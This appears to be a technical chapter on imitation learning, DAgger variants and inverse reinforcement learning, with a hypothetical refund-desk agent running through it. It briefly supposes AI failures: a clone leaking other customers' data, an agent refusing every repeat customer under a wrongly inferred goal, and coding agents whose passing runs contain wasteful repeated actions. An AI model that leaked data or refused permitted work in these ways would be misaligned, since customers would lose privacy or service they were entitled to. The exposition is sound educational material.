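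*Behavior Cloning Under PD Control* (Seo, 2026) analyses how a robot's controller settings affect errors in copying an expert. These settings determine how strongly the controller pulls the robot towards each commanded position and how much it damps the motion. Different settings amplify the same prediction errors by different amounts, so the setting with the lowest loss on held-out data is not always the least likely to fail.

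### A prohibition that rarely comes up

Suppose one in 1,000 requests at the refund desk is privacy-sensitive, meaning that someone asks for details of another customer's order, and the clerks always decline these requests. Clone A copies the clerks on every other request but always discloses the details, so its accuracy is 99.9%. Clone B never discloses the details, but on 1% of ordinary requests it does something a clerk wouldn't, such as asking for an unnecessary photograph. Its accuracy is 99.0%.

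A's average imitation error is a tenth of B's. But over 100,000 requests, A discloses customers' data 100 times and B never does. If the shop knows only the average error, it must allow for every error being a disclosure. To be sure that at most 1% of sensitive requests lead to disclosures, it would need an overall error rate of at most 0.001 × 0.01, or one in 100,000.

Training on the average loss has the same weakness. Suppose the agent declines sensitive requests with a probability of only 50%. Raising this to 100% would lower the average loss by 0.001 × log 2, or about 0.0007. Raising the probability of the clerk's action on ordinary requests from 98.0% to 98.1% would lower it by about 0.0010. So a barely noticeable improvement in routine work reduces the loss more than learning the privacy rule does.

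The log may also contain too few examples. With one request per conversation, 3,000 conversations include three sensitive requests on average, with a 5% chance of including none. If there are ten equally common kinds of sensitive request, such as a husband asking about a present or an employer checking a delivery, each kind has a 74% chance of being absent from the log. For a consistent expert, Rajaraman and colleagues trace all of cloning's error to states that never appear in the demonstrations.

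Their learner has no information about a state it hasn't seen, whereas a neural network generalises from similar ones. But the most similar requests in this log come from customers asking about their own orders, which the clerks answered, so the agent may answer the husband too. A language model's earlier training might make it more cautious, but the shop would have to test which cue the agent follows.

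A persistent caller adds to the risk. If the agent declines each attempt with 99% probability and the attempts are independent, a caller who tries 20 times has an 18.2% chance of getting the information. The agent can correct a wrongly refused refund by apologising and paying it, but it can't take back an address, so recovering at once makes no difference here.

The shop should therefore use staged requests to measure errors on sensitive requests separately. An agent that discloses order details in half of sensitive requests has a 61% chance of handling 1,000 randomly chosen requests without a disclosure, but only about a one-in-a-million chance of handling 20 staged sensitive ones without one. Adding 300 staged requests to the training log would raise the sensitive share from 0.1% to about 9%, which gives the privacy rule far more weight in the loss. Where possible, the shop's software should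 withhold order details from the agent until the caller has passed an identity check, so that the agent cannot disclose them by mistake.

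## Correcting the learner in situations it reaches itself

The usual remedy for covariate shift is on-policy data, meaning data from situations the learner's own actions produced. Ross and colleagues introduced the standard procedure for collecting it, DAgger (dataset aggregation).

### The DAgger algorithm

DAgger starts with a policy cloned from ordinary demonstrations, and then repeats four steps:

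1. Run the current policy. At each step, carry out the expert's action with probability β and the learner's action otherwise.
2. Label every situation in the run with the action the expert would take there, regardless of who acted.
3. Add these labels to all the data from earlier rounds.
4. Train a new policy on the whole collection, and reduce β.

At the end, the developer keeps whichever policy does best on validation runs, which may not be the last one.

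The expert's share β is useful early on, when a poor policy would lead to situations that a better one would avoid. β might fall from 1 to 0.5 to 0.25, but Ross and colleagues found that dropping it straight to 0 after the first round often works best. It has to approach zero because even at β = 0.05, 64% of 20-step conversations include at least one step by the expert and so differ from what the learner would produce alone.

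Ross and colleagues measured DAgger's task success in two video games. In a racing game whose track floats in space, policies cloned from a person's steering did not improve with more laps, because the laps were very similar and didn't show how to recover from mistakes. DAgger added about 1,000 labelled images per round, and after 15 rounds its policy never fell off the track. In Super Mario Bros., the expert always jumped well before an obstacle, so cloned policies often got stuck against obstacles. DAgger's early policies got stuck too, but the expert then labelled those situations and later policies learned to get free.

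### One round on the refund agent

Suppose the shop has cloned an agent from its 60,000 recorded pairs and now runs it on 200 claims, with β = 0. Old claims can supply the opening messages, but the logged customers were replying to a clerk. Once the agent does something the clerk didn't, a colleague or a language model has to play the customer. At 20 steps each, the 200 conversations produce 4,000 situations to label.

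In one conversation, a customer sends a photograph of a worn-out shoe heel, and the agent wrongly replies that a refund is on its way. The customer asks when the money will arrive. In the log, clerks heard this question only after genuine approvals, so the agent answers "three to five days". A clerk then labels both steps with the reply the agent should have given. The first label is a polite refusal that cites normal wear. The second leaves the false promise in the conversation and responds to it by apologising, correcting the mistake and offering to pass the claim to a manager.

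The shop adds the 4,000 labels to the original pairs, retrains the agent on all 64,000, and runs it on 200 new claims. The new agent may make fewer false promises but start withdrawing correct ones. If so, the clerk would label those mistakes in the second round.

At 30 seconds per label, one round takes 33 hours of a clerk's time. The shop can reduce this by letting the clerk approve acceptable replies instead of writing new ones. If 90% of replies are acceptable and approving one takes five seconds, the round takes just over eight hours. But a clerk who is skimming may approve replies they would never have written.

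### The linear bound and recoverability

A policy's excess cost is at most uHε, where ε is its error rate in the situations it reaches itself and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the cost if the expert then takes over. DAgger is a way to find a policy with a low ε.

To see why it works, take the simple case where β = 0. Let ℓᵢ(π) be the error rate of policy π in the situations that the learner reached in round i. The learner's policy in that round, πᵢ, comes from fitting all the earlier data. Under the theorem's assumptions, this strategy does nearly as well over N rounds as the best single policy that anyone could choose with hindsight:

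(ℓ₁(π₁) + ℓ₂(π₂) + … + ℓ_N(π_N)) / N ≤ ε_N + γ_N.

Here ε_N is the average error rate of that best single policy, and γ_N is a gap, known as the average regret, that shrinks towards zero as N grows. At least one of the N policies must do as well as their average, so that policy's error rate in the situations it reaches itself is at most ε_N + γ_N. After a number of rounds roughly proportional to uH, the gap adds only a constant to the total cost, so the excess cost is at most uHε_N plus a constant.

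The proof assumes a strongly convex loss, which is shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point. The loss for a neural network generally isn't strongly convex, so the theorem can guide work on language models, but its guarantee doesn't apply to them. The bound is also useful only if some available policy can match the expert in all the collected situations. Otherwise, ε_N stays large.

Recoverability means that u is small. With 20 steps and a 1% error rate, uHε is 0.2 if a wrong action causes only one bad step. If a wrong action can spoil all 20 steps, uHε is 4, the same as the quadratic bound for cloning. Disclosing an address is the second kind of mistake, but corrections can still help just before it happens. For example, if the agent has already confirmed to the husband that his wife placed an order, the clerk can label that situation with a refusal to say where the parcel is going.

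### Ways to spend the expert's time

Labelling afterwards works for a refund desk, where a clerk can read a conversation and consider each reply, but it works less well for driving. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues argue in *HG-DAgger* (2018) that people rely on feedback from the vehicle, so they steer differently when the car ignores them or responds only some of the time. In their human-gated version, the learner drives until the person judges the situation unsafe. The person then takes over, drives without interruption until the car is safe, and hands back control. The method adds only the person's actions during these takeovers to the training data.

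Kelly and colleagues compared the methods on a real car that had to weave between simulated parked cars. Each method started with the same policy, cloned from 10,000 labelled steps, and received up to 10,000 more steps over five rounds. In about 5,000 recorded steps of testing, the policy trained by cloning alone had one collision and left the road six times. The DAgger policy had one collision and left the road once, and the HG-DAgger policy had no collisions and stayed on the road. The test used only five arrangements of obstacles, and Kelly and colleagues warn that there is too little data for firm statistical conclusions. In simulation, DAgger became less stable in later rounds. They suspect this happened because the driver's labels got worse as the driver's share of control fell.

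HG-DAgger requires a person to watch constantly and react quickly, and it records only the problems that person notices. If a clerk does not realise that "the parcel arrives on Tuesday" discloses another customer's order, the clerk will not take over and the mistake will not be labelled. In DAgger, the clerk labels every step, which gives them a better chance of noticing the mistake.

*ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna et al., 2021) has the robot request a takeover when a situation is novel or risky, so that one person can supervise several robots. The algorithm measures novelty by training several policies on different samples of the demonstrations and checking how much their proposed actions differ. It measures risk by training another network to estimate how likely the current policy is to complete the task. The second measure is necessary because some familiar situations, such as bringing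 a fork close to someone's mouth, leave little room for error.

The supervisor sets a budget, such as 2% of steps, and the algorithm sets the novelty and risk thresholds so that 2% of previously visited situations exceed each one. If the agent's next 4,000 steps resemble those situations, between 80 and 160 of them will call for a takeover, with fewer when more of the novel situations are also risky.

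Hoque and colleagues express the burden on the supervisor as

B = C × (L + I),

where C is the number of takeovers, L is the time lost in switching in and out, and I is the number of actions per takeover. Suppose a clerk needs the equivalent of four steps to read into a conversation and return to other work. Three takeovers of two steps each cost 3 × (4 + 2) = 18, while one takeover of six steps costs 4 + 6 = 10. The clerk supplies six labels either way. ThriftyDAgger therefore uses a stricter threshold for returning control than for requesting help, which makes takeovers longer and less frequent.

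In a study, ten people each supervised three simulated robots while doing a task that required concentration. Compared with the next best algorithm, ThriftyDAgger improved the robots' performance by 80% and the people's by 58%. But it measures only the risk of failing to complete the task. An agent that discloses an address and closes the claim quickly would look safe, so the shop would need to make the risk network predict breaches too.

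### When interaction adds little

Corrections are less useful if the clone already handles most of the situations it reaches. Foster and colleagues' bound for cloning, which need not grow with the length of the task, is one reason to expect this in some settings. In *How to Guide Your Learner*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2023) found, for example, that DAgger had no advantage over cloning in a driving simulator. They suggest that cloning did well because the expert, a trained network, behaved consistently and the input was fairly simple. They also argue that driving often violates recoverability, since one bad action can end in a crash. In six Atari games with image input, cloning failed in most and DAgger did better than the other existing methods.

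When a person replaced the trained network as the driving expert, the clone's performance fell by 75%. HG-DAgger did only slightly better than cloning, even though the person tried hard to correct the learner. Liu and colleagues got better results with their method, which hands control to the expert when the learner's proposed action would lose more than a set amount of expected reward. This method also used fewer of the expert's actions than HG-DAgger, so the person's choice of when to intervene may partly explain HG-DAgger's weak results.

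Corrections also can't supply information that the policy doesn't receive. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) applied three rounds of HG-DAgger, with 40 corrections per round, to policies for a simulated robot that attaches a leg to a table. The corrections mainly fixed basic failures such as missed insertions. Some of the policies had learned from an expert that paused or realigned the leg according to a hidden count. These policies saw only the two latest images, so they couldn't tell how long they had been repeating a movement. Even after the corrections, they sometimes kept realigning the leg without ever inserting it.

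A refund agent could fail in the same way if it saw only the latest message. Suppose clerks ask for a photograph twice and then pass the claim to a manager. The agent would have no record of how often it had asked, so the clerks' labels would give different actions for seemingly identical situations. The shop should give the agent the whole conversation before paying for more labels.

### Switching from student to expert

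Two recent studies apply these ideas to language models that fix software. Both use SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bug reports. For each one, the model must search the codebase, edit it, and submit a fix that passes the project's tests. Epoch AI (2026), in *SWE-bench Verified*, rated this benchmark flawed. OpenAI had earlier audited 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% had tests that reject correct solutions. It also found that leading models had seen some problems in training. The scores are therefore useful only for comparing training methods within one study.

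In *Imitation Learning for Multi-Turn LM Agents via On-Policy Expert Corrections* (2025), Lauffer, Deng and colleagues let a student model start each task, then switched to a stronger expert model at a random turn between 0 and 30. In one run, the student spent 29 turns failing to find the bug before the expert took over and fixed it. The researchers kept only the runs whose final code passed the tests and trained the student only on the expert's part. In AggreVaTe, a related scheme from Ross and Bagnell's *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning* (2014), the learner also starts and the expert finishes.

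The two students had 7 billion (7B) and 32 billion (32B) parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network, and both had already learned from full expert runs. Compared with further cloning on such runs, the corrections raised the share of bugs fixed by a relative 14% for the 7B student and 13% for the 32B student. For example, the 32B student fixed 39.0% of the bugs after training on 961 corrected runs and 961 full expert runs, 4.6 percentage points more than after training on 2,000 full expert runs. Mixing corrected runs with full expert runs worked better than using either alone.

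Lauffer and colleagues also measured covariate shift directly. They converted the history of each run into numbers and compared the student's distribution with the expert's. The gap between the two shrank slightly over the first ten turns or so, then grew sharply until about turn 30 and more slowly after that, even though the student had been cloned from the expert.

Some runs that passed every test still contained bad conduct, such as reading the same files over and over. The researchers removed a run if it took an identical action three times in a row or used file-reading commands at least 20 times in a row. This removed 8.5% of the runs for the 7B student and 3.6% for the 32B student. Leaving them in reduced the 32B student's score from 40.0% to 36.4%. On a different set of bugs, SWE-bench Lite, it reduced the 7B student's score from 17% to 11%, below the 13.3% it had before this training.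 A shop that keeps every conversation with the right refund decision could similarly keep some that disclose another customer's data.

Training on the student's own turns also caused trouble. When the 32B student was trained on both its own turns and the expert's, it scored 31.8%, barely above its starting score of 31.2%. The 7B student's score did not change.

This method doesn't have DAgger's theoretical guarantee, and it can waste much of the expert's work. On a harder set of training tasks, only 12% of runs ended in a working fix, so the researchers had to discard the rest.

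### Labelling every turn, and on-policy distillation

Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026) stayed closer to the original algorithm in *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*. At each turn, either the student or a stronger teacher model was chosen at random to act, and the teacher's share of turns fell during training. The teacher also labelled every turn with the action it would take. The team trained students with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters and tested them on the 466 SWE-bench Verified tasks that the team could run.

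One of the methods they compared with was on-policy distillation. In this method, the student produces the whole run, and the teacher reports how probable it finds each token the student wrote. Training reduces the average, over the student's own text, of

log(student's probability / teacher's probability).

Suppose the refund agent gives a 50% probability to a phrase that confirms the wife's order, and the teacher gives it 0.1%. The natural logarithm of 0.5/0.001 is about 6.2, so training pushes the agent strongly away from that phrase. In DAgger, the teacher would instead write its own reply, such as a refusal to discuss another customer's order, and the agent would learn to reproduce that reply.

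On-policy distillation therefore needs a teacher whose token probabilities the developer can read. Many commercial models do not provide them, and a clerk cannot. On-policy distillation also starts slowly with a weak student, because the teacher mostly scores runs that have already gone wrong. DAgger avoids this by letting the teacher take many of the early turns.

The table gives the percentage of tasks that each student solved.

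| Training method | 4B student | 8B student |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 11.2 | 7.7 |
| Cloning full teacher runs | 22.9 | 23.4 |
| On-policy distillation | 23.4 | 26.2 |
| Student starts, teacher finishes | 24.5 | 27.3 |
| DAgger | 27.3 | 29.8 |

DAgger beat the best baseline, on-policy distillation, by 3.9 percentage points for one student and 3.6 for the other, or about 18 and 17 of the 466 tasks. If the two scores being compared came from independent samples of that size, the standard error of each difference would be just under 3 points, so chance could account for some of the gain. Both students improved, though, and both also did slightly better on 100 separate tasks, which is somewhat reassuring.

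Other measurements support the proposed explanation. After 3,000 training samples, the 4B student solved 20% of a 100-task subset with DAgger and 13% with on-policy distillation, which fits a slow start for distillation. Li and colleagues also used the log ratio above to measure how far the student was from the teacher in situations the student had reached itself. With cloning, this distance fell from about 0.27 to 0.10 but rose to 0.126 as training continued. With DAgger, it stayed near 0.10.

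The best way to use an expert depends on how expensive their time is. A teacher model can label every turn at little expense. For a clerk, it might be better to take over a simulated conversation halfway through and finish it, because the customer then responds to the clerk's replies and the shop can check how the claim ended. In a 20-step conversation, the clerk writes about ten replies instead of twenty labels, but the agent's earlier mistakes stay unlabelled.

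### From working code to norms

Both language-agent studies measure whether code passes tests, so applying their results to norms is an inference. It is plausible because a label can show how to stop a disclosure just as it can show how to recover from opening the wrong file. But tests can check a code fix automatically, whereas a breach of privacy may not affect the outcome of a claim. A round of 200 ordinary conversations may also include no privacy-sensitive requests.

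The driving study by Liu and colleagues comes closer to dealing with norms, since its simulated car was supposed to obey traffic rules as well as arrive quickly. But the study reports total reward and success rate, which don't show how often the car broke a rule.

The shop could test this inference by training two copies of its cloned agent, using the same amount of clerk time for each. One copy would get more demonstrations of how to handle staged privacy requests, and the other would get corrections to its own handling of them. The shop could then give both copies new requests, including some that begin after the agent has already confirmed that an order exists, and count how often each discloses the address.

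## Inferring the expert's goals from behaviour

Even a log full of corrections does not record what the clerks were trying to achieve. If they ask customers to return the box with the shoes, a clone learns to ask for the box, whether the clerks wanted to resell the shoes or to check a serial number. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function that would explain the recorded behaviour, and the developer can then train an agent to earn that reward. Researchers usually judge these methods by how closely the inferred reward matches the expert's or by how much of the expert's reward the agent earns, but neither measure shows whether the agent follows a norm.

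### Copying or surpassing the expert

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) write that developers often prefer a reward to a copied policy when the agent has to outperform people, work in a new environment, or be interpretable. A reward is also usually a much shorter description of a task than a policy is.

Suppose the shop replaces its order software. A clone may have learned that clerks open the third tab before paying a refund, but the new software has no third tab. An agent that has inferred that clerks want to know the delivery date can look for it on the new screen. Such an agent might also do better than the clerks. If they search a customer's earlier claims by hand and miss some, an agent with the goal of catching repeat claims could search them all.

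The same freedom makes a wrong goal more dangerous. An agent that inferred the goal "pay nothing to people who claim repeatedly" might refuse every customer who had ever returned a pair of shoes. No clerk did this, so the log contains no example showing that it is a mistake.

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano makes the case for staying close to the expert in Arbital's *Elaborations on apprenticeship learning*. He contrasts two kinds of learner. A liberal learner tries to uncover the expert's actual goals and pursue them, which requires a model of the expert's limits as well as assumptions about which goals are likely. A conservative learner tries to do at least as well as the expert according to every reward function in some large class. If J_R(π) is the expected total reward of policy π under reward function R, the conservative learner needs

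J_R(π) ≥ J_R(expert) for every R in the class.

If the class contains every possible reward function, the agent must act exactly as the expert does in the situations it reaches, because any difference will score worse under some reward in the class. A smaller class can allow the agent to improve on the expert. For example, if every reward in the class treats a faster correct answer as at least as good, the agent may answer faster.

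Christiano prefers the conservative version because he doesn't trust an inferred reward for evaluating policies very unlike the expert's. This version requires that a person first be able to do the task in much the same way as the agent. If the agent has only photographs of shoes, for example, a clerk who usually judges shoes by handling them would have to work from photographs too.

To get beyond the expert's level, Christiano suggests bootstrapping, in which the agent copies a person helped by AI assistants that learn by the same method. At the refund desk, one assistant might compare photographs while another finds earlier claims. The agent would learn from the clerk's assisted decisions, which should be better than the unaided ones, and could then help the clerk produce the next set. The Arbital essay presents this as a research proposal and reports no experiment, and Christiano expects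 the training data to be expensive.

### Matching the expert's averages

The weighted sum of features that Abbeel and Ng assumed can be written R(s) = w · φ(s), where φ(s) lists the features of a state and w their weights. The feature expectations of a policy are the totals it can expect to accumulate:

μ(π) = E[φ(s₀) + γφ(s₁) + γ²φ(s₂) + …].

The discount rate γ is slightly below 1, so a feature counts for a little less with each step of delay. The expected total reward of a policy π is w · μ(π). A policy with the same feature expectations as the expert therefore has the same expected total reward, whatever the weights are.

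A close match is nearly as good as an exact one. According to course slides from McGill University (2024), if the differences between the two lists of feature expectations add up to at most ε, and every weight lies between −1 and 1, the two policies' rewards differ by at most ε. Suppose the clerks escalate 10% of claims, run a full identity check on 95% and spend 0.07 hours on each claim. If the agent's figures are 12%, 93% and 0.08 hours, the differences add up to 0.02 + 0.02 + 0.01 = 0.05. For any weights in that range, the agent's reward is then at most 0.05 below the clerks'.

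The algorithm starts with any policy and looks for the weights under which the expert beats it by the widest margin. It then trains a new policy to do well under those weights, looks for weights under which the expert beats all the policies so far, and repeats these steps until the margin is small. According to slides from the University of Toronto, the number of demonstrations needed grows with the number of features but does not depend on the number of states or the complexity of the expert's policy.

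Although this is a form of inverse reinforcement learning, its guarantee is conservative in Christiano's sense. It covers every weighted sum of the chosen features but nothing outside them, and an agent can match the clerks' averages and still commit a breach. Suppose 5 callers in every 100 are impostors, and the clerks skip the full check only for 5 genuine customers. An agent that skips it only for the 5 impostors checks 95% of callers, just as the clerks do. To distinguish the two, the developer would have to add a separate feature for disclosures to people who are not the customer.

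### Maximum entropy

Real clerks are inconsistent, and no informative reward makes all their conversations optimal. In 2008, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the assumption of perfect choice with a probability for every possible run. When each action has a certain outcome, the probability of a run ξ is

P(ξ | w) = exp(w · f(ξ)) / Σ exp(w · f(ξ′)),

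where f(ξ) is the run's feature total and the sum is over all possible runs ξ′. A run that earns one point more is e, or about 2.7, times as likely.

The developer chooses the weights that make the recorded runs most probable. Each step raises a weight if the expert accumulates more of that feature than the model predicts, and lowers it if the expert accumulates less. At the best fit, the model's feature averages match the expert's. Of the many distributions over runs with those averages, the model's has the highest entropy, meaning it is as random as the averages allow. The same group used over 100,000 miles of GPS records from Pittsburgh taxis to fit weights for features such as road type and number of lanes, then used the result to recommend routes.

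Outcomes at a refund desk depend partly on chance, since nobody knows how a customer will reply. For such cases, researchers often assume that the expert's policy maximises

E[Σ γᵗ (R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁) + αH(π(sₜ)))],

where H measures how random the policy is in a given state and α sets how much randomness is worth. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, explain why this may suit people. A traveller can take a direct train or a slightly faster route with several changes. A perfect planner takes the faster route, but someone who may miss a connection has reason to prefer the direct train.

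### Learning from comparisons

A person can also compare two runs, with total rewards A and B. As with ranked demonstrations, the probability that they prefer the first is p = eᴬ / (eᴬ + eᴮ). The developer adjusts the reward function to minimise

−y log p − (1 − y) log(1 − p),

where y is 1 if the person preferred the first run and 0 if they preferred the second.

Comparisons can reveal preferences that demonstrations of good conduct don't. If clerks always run the full identity check, their log is consistent with any reward that ranks this check first. An AI system can't tell from the log whether the clerks would rather use a quick check or refuse to help when the full check is unavailable. A manager can compare those two options directly.

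A verdict of "better" does not show how much better one run is than another. When y is 1, the loss keeps falling as A − B grows, so the data alone put no upper limit on the difference. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses graded comparisons, where y can take any value from 0 to 1. If y is 0.73, for example, the loss is lowest when A exceeds B by about 1. The paper suggests that people could rate each run on a scale, and the developer would calculate y from those ratings.

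### The slow check and the quick check

A small example shows how much of an inferred reward comes from assumptions. Before discussing an order, a clerk can run a slow check that protects the customer's privacy or a quick one that protects it less well. She chooses the slow check 95% of the time. Treat this as a single decision with no later consequences, and assume she is Boltzmann-rational, which means that better options are more likely but never certain:

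P(slow) = exp(βR_slow) / (exp(βR_slow) + exp(βR_quick)).

The parameter β describes how reliably her choices follow her goals. At β = 0 she chooses at random, and at a very high β she almost always takes the better option. Dividing the two probabilities gives

β(R_slow − R_quick) = ln(0.95 / 0.05) = ln 19 ≈ 2.94.

If β is 1, the slow check is worth 2.94 points more to her than the quick one, and if β is 2, only 1.47 points more. She may care strongly about privacy and be rather careless, or care half as much and be twice as reliable. Both descriptions predict that she will choose the slow check 95% of the time, so watching her for longer will not show which is correct.

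More data reduces sampling error. After 200 observed choices, a 95% confidence interval for the product runs from about 2.3 to 3.6, and it narrows as the log grows. But even unlimited data would not determine the two factors separately, so only their product is identifiable.

If the same β governs all of her choices, an error in it does little harm, because it scales every reward difference equally and leaves their order unchanged. Skalse and Abate count this among the errors that inverse reinforcement learning tolerates. The error matters when someone combines the inferred reward with a number from another source. Suppose the manager subtracts 2 points from the slow check's reward for the time it takes during the Christmas rush. If the developer assumed β = 1, the agent keeps using the slow check, since 2.94 is more than 2. If the developer assumed β = 2, the agent switches to the quick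 one.

The inference can also be wrong if β varies. Suppose the clerk chooses the slow check only 80% of the time in the evening, which gives a product of ln 4, or 1.39. An algorithm that assumes a constant β infers that the clerk values privacy less than half as much in the evening. But the log would be the same if the clerk's values were unchanged and tiredness had lowered β.

The example also shows that this model fits prohibitions awkwardly, because only an infinite difference in reward would reduce the probability of a forbidden act to zero. If a clerk refuses all of 1,000 requests for a stranger's address, the data support a product of at least about 5.8, with 95% confidence. No finite number of refusals would show that no reward could outweigh the rule. Methods that learn constraints separately from rewards avoid this difficulty.

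### Many rewards fit one policy

Ng and Russell had already noted that many rewards fit any given behaviour. Skalse and Abate worked out exactly which rewards the common models of choice can't tell apart. Some of the ambiguity is harmless. Multiplying every reward by 3 changes no decision, and neither does potential shaping, which gives points for entering a state and takes them back on leaving it:

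R₂(s, a, s′) = R₁(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Here Φ can be any function of the state. For example, let γ be 0.99, and let Φ be 1,000 for the state "identity confirmed" and 0 elsewhere. Suppose every conversation leaves that state at the next step. Entering the state adds 990 points. Leaving it subtracts 1,000 points one step later, which discounting reduces to 0.99 × 1,000 = 990. The two cancel, so all policies rank the same under the new reward as under the old one.

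How much more uncertainty remains about the expert's goals depends on how she chooses her actions. If a clerk always takes the best action, we cannot tell from the log how bad the alternatives are. If she makes mistakes as the Boltzmann or maximum-entropy model assumes, we can infer how bad she thinks each mistake is from how often she makes it. With unlimited data, her behaviour would then determine how her reward ranks every policy in that environment. A clerk who sometimes makes mistakes can therefore be more informative than a perfect one, provided that the model of her mistakes is right.

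This result applies only to the environment where the expert was observed. For example, suppose a shop's clerks refund customers before the returned goods arrive, and 2% of customers never send them. One possible reward deducts 50 points when the goods never arrive. Another deducts 1 point for every early refund, whether or not the goods arrive. Since 2% of 50 is 1, both deduct an average of 1 point per early refund. If both also deduct 2 points for making a customer wait, the early refund scores higher under either reward, so they predict the same behaviour throughout the shop.

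Now the company uses the learned reward at a branch where 10% of customers never send the goods. The first reward subtracts 5 points for an early refund, so waiting scores higher, while the second still subtracts 1, so paying scores higher. Skalse and Abate prove in general that the standard models cannot guarantee safe transfer to new environments. This result weakens one of the main reasons for inferring a reward.

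### A wrong model of how the expert chooses

All of this assumes that the algorithm has the right model of the clerk. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) examined what happens when it doesn't. They measured the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that both rank all policies the same way and 0.5 means that they are nearly unrelated. For the standard models, the error can't be guaranteed to stay below 0.5 if the assumed discount rate differs at all from the expert's, or if the algorithm is slightly wrong about how actions change the situation.

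The shaping example shows how a small error in the discount rate can matter. An algorithm that assumes γ = 0.99 could return a reward that includes the 990 points for confirming an identity and the 1,000-point deduction afterwards, because the two cancel at that rate. Suppose the clerk's discount rate is really 0.98, and the developer uses 0.98 to train the agent. The deduction then counts for only 980 points, so each visit to the state earns a net 10 points. If less than 10 points is at stake in everything else, the agent will take extra steps to confirm identities. Training with 0.99 would not restore the guarantee, because the clerk's true reward might contain terms that cancel only at 0.98.

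This is a worst case. By the theorem, such a reward would fit the data, but an algorithm that prefers small numbers would be unlikely to return it. Skalse and Abate suggest that a narrower set of candidate rewards could avoid some of these failures, although the developer would have to ensure the set still contained the true reward. They also note that estimates of how people discount the future vary widely, so a developer can't just look up the right value.

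Small errors in the observed behaviour cause a similar problem. A clerk who slightly prefers the slow check might choose it 50.1% of the time, and one who slightly prefers the quick check might choose the slow one 49.9% of the time. Their policies are almost identical, but their rewards rank the checks in opposite order. An observer would need nearly a million recorded choices to be reasonably sure which check the first clerk prefers. A wrong answer does little harm if she is almost indifferent, but it does more if she cares a great deal and was merely rushed.

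The algorithm may also rely on a wrong assumption about which options the clerk had. If one branch's software never offered the quick check, its clerks would use the slow one every time, and an algorithm that assumed both were available would infer that the clerks valued privacy very highly. Skalse and Abate cite work by Freedman, Shah and Dragan which found that such errors can be catastrophic in some cases.

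### Why simplicity does not separate values from biases

A natural response is to let the algorithm learn both the clerk's values and her way of choosing, and to prefer the simplest combination that fits. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this fails. They call the expert's way of turning a reward into actions a planner, and they assume that the algorithm already knows the expert's policy perfectly. At least four kinds of explanation then fit a clerk who protects privacy:

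- She values privacy and chooses sensibly, apart from some ordinary human biases.
- She wants to violate privacy and her planner does the opposite of what a sensible one would do.
- She values nothing, and her planner produces these actions whatever the reward is.
- She wants nothing except to take, in each situation, exactly the action she takes.

The second explanation reverses the signs of both β and the difference in reward. In the example of the two checks, β could be −1 and the difference −2.94, and the product would still be 2.94.

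Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Any explanation that fits must contain enough information to produce the clerk's policy. Given the policy, the third and fourth explanations each take only a few more lines of code, so neither can be much longer than the shortest explanation that fits. The second only adds two minus signs to the first, so it is about as simple. We therefore can't identify the sensible explanation by preferring short programs.

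They also argue that the sensible explanation is probably longer than the empty ones, because it has to specify each bias in detail. People in different cultures also disagree about what counts as a bias, and the same person may change their mind about it. This part of the argument is a conjecture that they support with examples but do not prove. The rest of the argument depends on using a "reasonable" programming language, since one could invent a language in which the sensible explanation is very short.

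Inferring goals is still possible despite this result, since people do it all the time and their judgements often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about which goals are likely and what roughly rational behaviour looks like. They call these assumptions normative because observation alone cannot supply them. Requiring β to be positive is one such assumption. In the example, it rules out the explanation that the clerk secretly wants to violate privacy, but it does not distinguish a tired clerk from an indifferent one.

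### Ways to narrow the possibilities

Observing the clerks in several environments helps with some of these problems. If the shop also collects records from the branch where 10% of customers keep the goods, and clerks there wait for the parcel, the reward with a flat 1-point deduction no longer fits their behaviour. Skalse and Abate cite work by Cao and colleagues showing that combining environments reduces the ambiguity when the expert follows the maximum-entropy model. But Armstrong and Mindermann point out that more environments may not separate the expert's values from their biases, because the expert can have the same bias in all of them.

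Other kinds of feedback can provide information that behaviour doesn't. A manager can compare options that clerks never choose, and a clerk can explain why she skipped a check. In an assistance game, the agent accounts for its uncertainty about the person's reward and can learn more by interacting with them. People's answers also need interpretation, since even the order of the questions can change what they say about their own values.

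A developer can also model known biases. Researchers have built versions of inverse reinforcement learning for people who overvalue immediate rewards and for people who dislike risk. Skalse and Abate report that Chan and colleagues found large errors in the inferred reward when the model of how people choose was wrong, and smaller errors when it was more accurate. This is encouraging evidence that partial improvements help, which the theorems alone might lead one to doubt. A developer can also try to learn the model from data, but Shah and colleagues had significant practical difficulties when they tried this.

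The refund desk could estimate a clerk's reliability from decisions where everyone knows the right answer, such as choosing between two postage labels. Suppose she picks the right label 95% of the time during the day and 80% in the evening. Her log odds of being right fall from 2.94 to 1.39, the same drop as for the identity checks, which suggests that she is tired, not that her values have changed. This inference relies on the normative assumption that tiredness affects both decisions equally.

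Finally, the agent may not need to know which reward is right, because many candidates can recommend the same action. The developer can test whether they do. If β is between 0.5 and 1, the slow check is worth between 2.94 and 5.89 points more than the quick one. This exceeds the manager's Christmas charge of 2 points across the whole range, so the agent should use the slow check. If β could be as high as 2, the candidates disagree, and the agent should follow the clerks' existing practice or ask. When the candidates agree, the agent can use the inferred goal to extend the clerks' conduct to new cases without trusting a single reward. However, if the developer's list omits the true reward, the candidates can agree on the wrong action.

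### Learning how people weigh several values

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues applied these methods to value systems, by which they mean the weights an individual gives to values such as comfort and sustainability. They first learned a separate reward function for each value from graded comparisons, then used maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning to infer an individual's weights from that individual's behaviour.

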